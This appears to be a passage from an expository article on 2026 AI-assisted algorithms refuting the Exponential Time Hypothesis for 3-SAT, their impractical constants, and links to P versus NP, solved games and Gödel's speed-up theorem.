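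$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

Theorists write such a running time as 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Under the hypothesis, each extra variable would, on average, multiply the worst-case time by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. With the new algorithms, the average factor falls towards 1 as formulas grow, though extremely slowly.

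Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI dated its preprint October 17 and announced the result on October 26. Both companies had their results proved in Lean. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Szeider confirmed this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean version of that proof has a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

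Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the original. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, John D. Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas were their own.

### How the new method counts solutions

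*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small formula, (x or y) and (y or z), which five of the eight possible assignments satisfy. If the two clauses shared no variable, an algorithm could count the solutions of each separately and multiply the counts. For a formula with 100 variables in two independent halves, that means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In the example formula, the shared variable y prevents the algorithm from counting the clauses separately.

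The method replaces y in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) times y plus T times z, where T is a number the algorithm can choose. It gives each clause a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, using a formula that also accepts fractions, then multiplies the scores and adds up the products over all assignments:

| y | z | Sum over both values of x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
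| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2(1 − T) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 0 the formula is the original one, and the total is the answer, 5. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T with a slope of −2, so the algorithm can go back to T = 0 by adding 2, which gives 5 without directly counting the original formula's solutions.

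Larger formulas give a more complicated curve, and the algorithm needs its value and rates of change at several points. The algorithm also can't cut every link between the parts, so it passes short summaries between them, such as how many variables in a part are true, and tries every combination of summaries. The preprint balances the work these steps require so that all of it stays well below 2ⁿ for large enough n. A second method, in an appendix, combines small tables of numbers along a network and achieves the better bound above.

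### Formulas large enough to benefit

An asymptotic bound describes growth and leaves out constant factors, which in this case are enormous. If the constant hidden in OpenAI's exponent were 1, the exponent for a formula with a million variables would be about 0.71n, compared with 0.39n for the older 1.307ⁿ algorithm. The new bound would become the better one only at around 10⁷⁹ variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dias and Lima calculate that with a hidden constant of 3, the bound would not beat even trying every assignment until about 10¹²⁶ variables.

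The actual constants are larger. Three analyses have worked out the sizes below which the algorithms offer no guaranteed gain:

| Analysis | Algorithm | No guaranteed gain below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Szeider | OpenAI, main text | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| Szeider | OpenAI, appendix | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| Dias and Lima | OpenAI, appendix, limited number of clauses per variable | 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses |
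| Majdoddin | Anthropic, all 3-SAT formulas | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| Majdoddin | Anthropic, one clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses |

The three analyses use different tests. Szeider finds where OpenAI's algorithm stops simply trying every assignment, and Dias and Lima find where its proven running time drops below 2ⁿ. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones. By proving several refinements, Majdoddin lowers the last two figures to an estimated 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables and about 2^420 clauses. Even 2^420 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2^266.

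Majdoddin defines a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and shows, in a simplified cost model, that none of them has an advantage on general 3-SAT formulas below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever their constants. Further tuning would therefore not be enough, and a practical version would need a different construction. The result doesn't rule one out, and the first refutations are only weeks old.

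Nobody appears to have implemented either algorithm. Dias and Lima's experiments only confirm the identity behind the interpolation method, by brute force, on 30 random formulas with four to seven variables. According to Majdoddin, both original papers say the algorithms are not meant to be run. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm would only try every assignment.

The result also doesn't show how to improve clause learning. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas with enough clauses almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. A solver that only learns clauses by resolution therefore cannot match the new bound on these formulas, however good its choices are. The new algorithms reach that bound by doing algebra on sums over assignments. They also count every solution, while a solver can stop after finding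 one.

Worst-case bounds have never predicted whether real solvers would be fast or slow. For a 3-SAT formula with a million variables, the older guarantee allows more than 10^116,000 steps, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas of that size. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) uses the refutation to argue that complexity theory has lost sight of what "efficient" meant in practice. He traces the problem to 1965, when Jack Edmonds wanted to call his matching algorithm efficient but had no precise way to say so. Recht's criticism is fair to make of anyone who expects the refutation to speed up SAT solving, but theorists mostly used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard.

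### P versus NP

Hundreds of results had the form "if ETH is true, this problem has no faster algorithm". With ETH refuted, they no longer give a reason to think that those problems are hard, though the problems may still be just as hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying instead on a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than any of these powers, so it does not refute the older conjecture, and slightly weaker versions of many of the old results still follow from that conjecture.

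P versus NP is the question of whether some algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time, such as n³ steps, and the new algorithms are nowhere near that fast. They don't even help with other hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating those into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If a problem with n cities becomes a formula with n² variables, an exponent slightly smaller than n² is still much larger than the exponent of n that existing methods achieve. Fortnow points out that subexponential algorithms for all NP problems would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps. Weeks earlier, he had written in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the 372 open problems OpenAI had just solved brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

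In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols in a fixed formal system. If the time grew only in proportion to k or k², he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. With a practical method of this kind, a machine could find a proof of any theorem that has one of manageable length, without any change to its axioms. If P differs from NP, no method is fast for every statement, but one could still be fast for most of the statements people care about, as SAT solvers are for most industrial formulas.

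### Perfect play

The limit in a game is perfect play, which means never making a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A game is solved when someone has proved the result of perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of work, by proving that it is a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the team needed to examine only about 10¹⁴. Proving that a player can hold a draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, and alpha-beta search saves work in the same way.

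A proof can establish who wins a game without identifying the winning moves. In Hex, the first player can always win from an empty board of any size. Hex can't end in a draw, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. This proof requires no search, but it doesn't show where to play, so a program still has to search for good moves.

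Chess and Go are unsolved. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, while complete chess tables cover only positions with at most seven pieces. Theorists have proved that when the board can grow to any size, deciding the winner takes exponential time for chess without the fifty-move rule and for Go under Japanese rules. Unlike hardness results for SAT, these proofs don't depend on an open conjecture. But they don't directly apply to a board of fixed size, because one enormous table could hold all its positions.

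Flattening ratings are weak evidence that an engine is close to perfect. Two adults who know noughts and crosses draw every game and have equal ratings, and a perfect player would have the same rating. Top chess engines also draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, but this could mean either that they rarely make losing mistakes or that their opponents fail to exploit them. The shrinking Elo gain per doubling of computing time is ambiguous for the same reason.

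Game pairs give firmer evidence, because a perfect player scores at least one point out of two in every pair. If the opening is a win for White, a perfect player wins as White and may lose as Black, and if the opening is a draw, it can at least draw both games. An engine that scores less than one point has made at least one mistake that changed a result. Stockfish 19 loses some pairs to Stockfish 18, so it too is imperfect, at least in the sharp openings that testers use. A tied pair doesn't show that either engine played perfectly, because both may have made mistakes.

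Draws limit how high ratings can go in chess, but they hardly do so in Go, where half-point komi rules out most draws. But a Go program's rating can keep rising while the program still misjudges positions that people understand easily, as KataGo did with ring-shaped groups.

### What new axioms add

Better search can in principle solve any propositional formula and any finite game. In arithmetic, however, a given set of axioms leaves some true statements without a proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, can prove its own consistency.

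Stronger axioms can also shorten proofs of statements that weaker axioms can already prove. Let S be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10^1,000 symbols." If such a proof existed, S would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove this by a computation that verifies the proof. Peano arithmetic would then prove both S and its negation, so if it is consistent, S is true.

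Peano arithmetic can prove S by checking that no string of fewer than 10^1,000 symbols is a proof of S. But because S is true, any proof of it in Peano arithmetic has at least 10^1,000 symbols, more than the universe could store. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the argument in the last paragraph becomes a complete proof in set theory. Written out in full, that proof would fit on an ordinary computer.

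Gödel stated the general result, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. Extending arithmetic to reason about sets of numbers, and then about sets of those sets, gives much shorter proofs of some theorems at each step. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems provable in both systems have a proof of length k in the stronger system but no proof of length f(k) or less in the weaker one. The gap therefore has no computable limit, whereas between propositional proof systems it is at most exponential.

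S is artificial, but Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns sequences of trees (branching diagrams) in which the kth tree has at most n + k nodes. In every long enough sequence of this kind, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each n separately, but the shortest proofs grow faster than a tower of n exponentials. Stronger axioms prove it for all n at once.

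A system with fixed axioms can still use part of this saving. It can treat "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an assumption, though not as an axiom, and prove "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then S". This proof is almost as short as the one from the stronger axioms, but the system can't remove that assumption from the result. Better search can explore the consequences of any axiom it is given, but it can't establish that an axiom independent of the old ones is true.

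It is unclear how often this matters in ordinary mathematics. Before November 2026, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was true but unprovable from the usual axioms. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

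People and AI found the proof without changing Lean's logic, which Mario Carneiro had shown in 2019 to be about as strong as standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. Those foundations are decades old, so only the proof had been missing. Lean users can define new objects and prove lemmas about them, which shortens proofs as Cook's extra variables do, but definitions don't make any new statement about the old objects provable.

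The proof also became much shorter within days. A version posted on November 25 has 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and Lean checks it by the same rules. Lean's logic can't settle some other questions, however long anyone searches. It can't prove its own consistency, and it can't prove or disprove the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.
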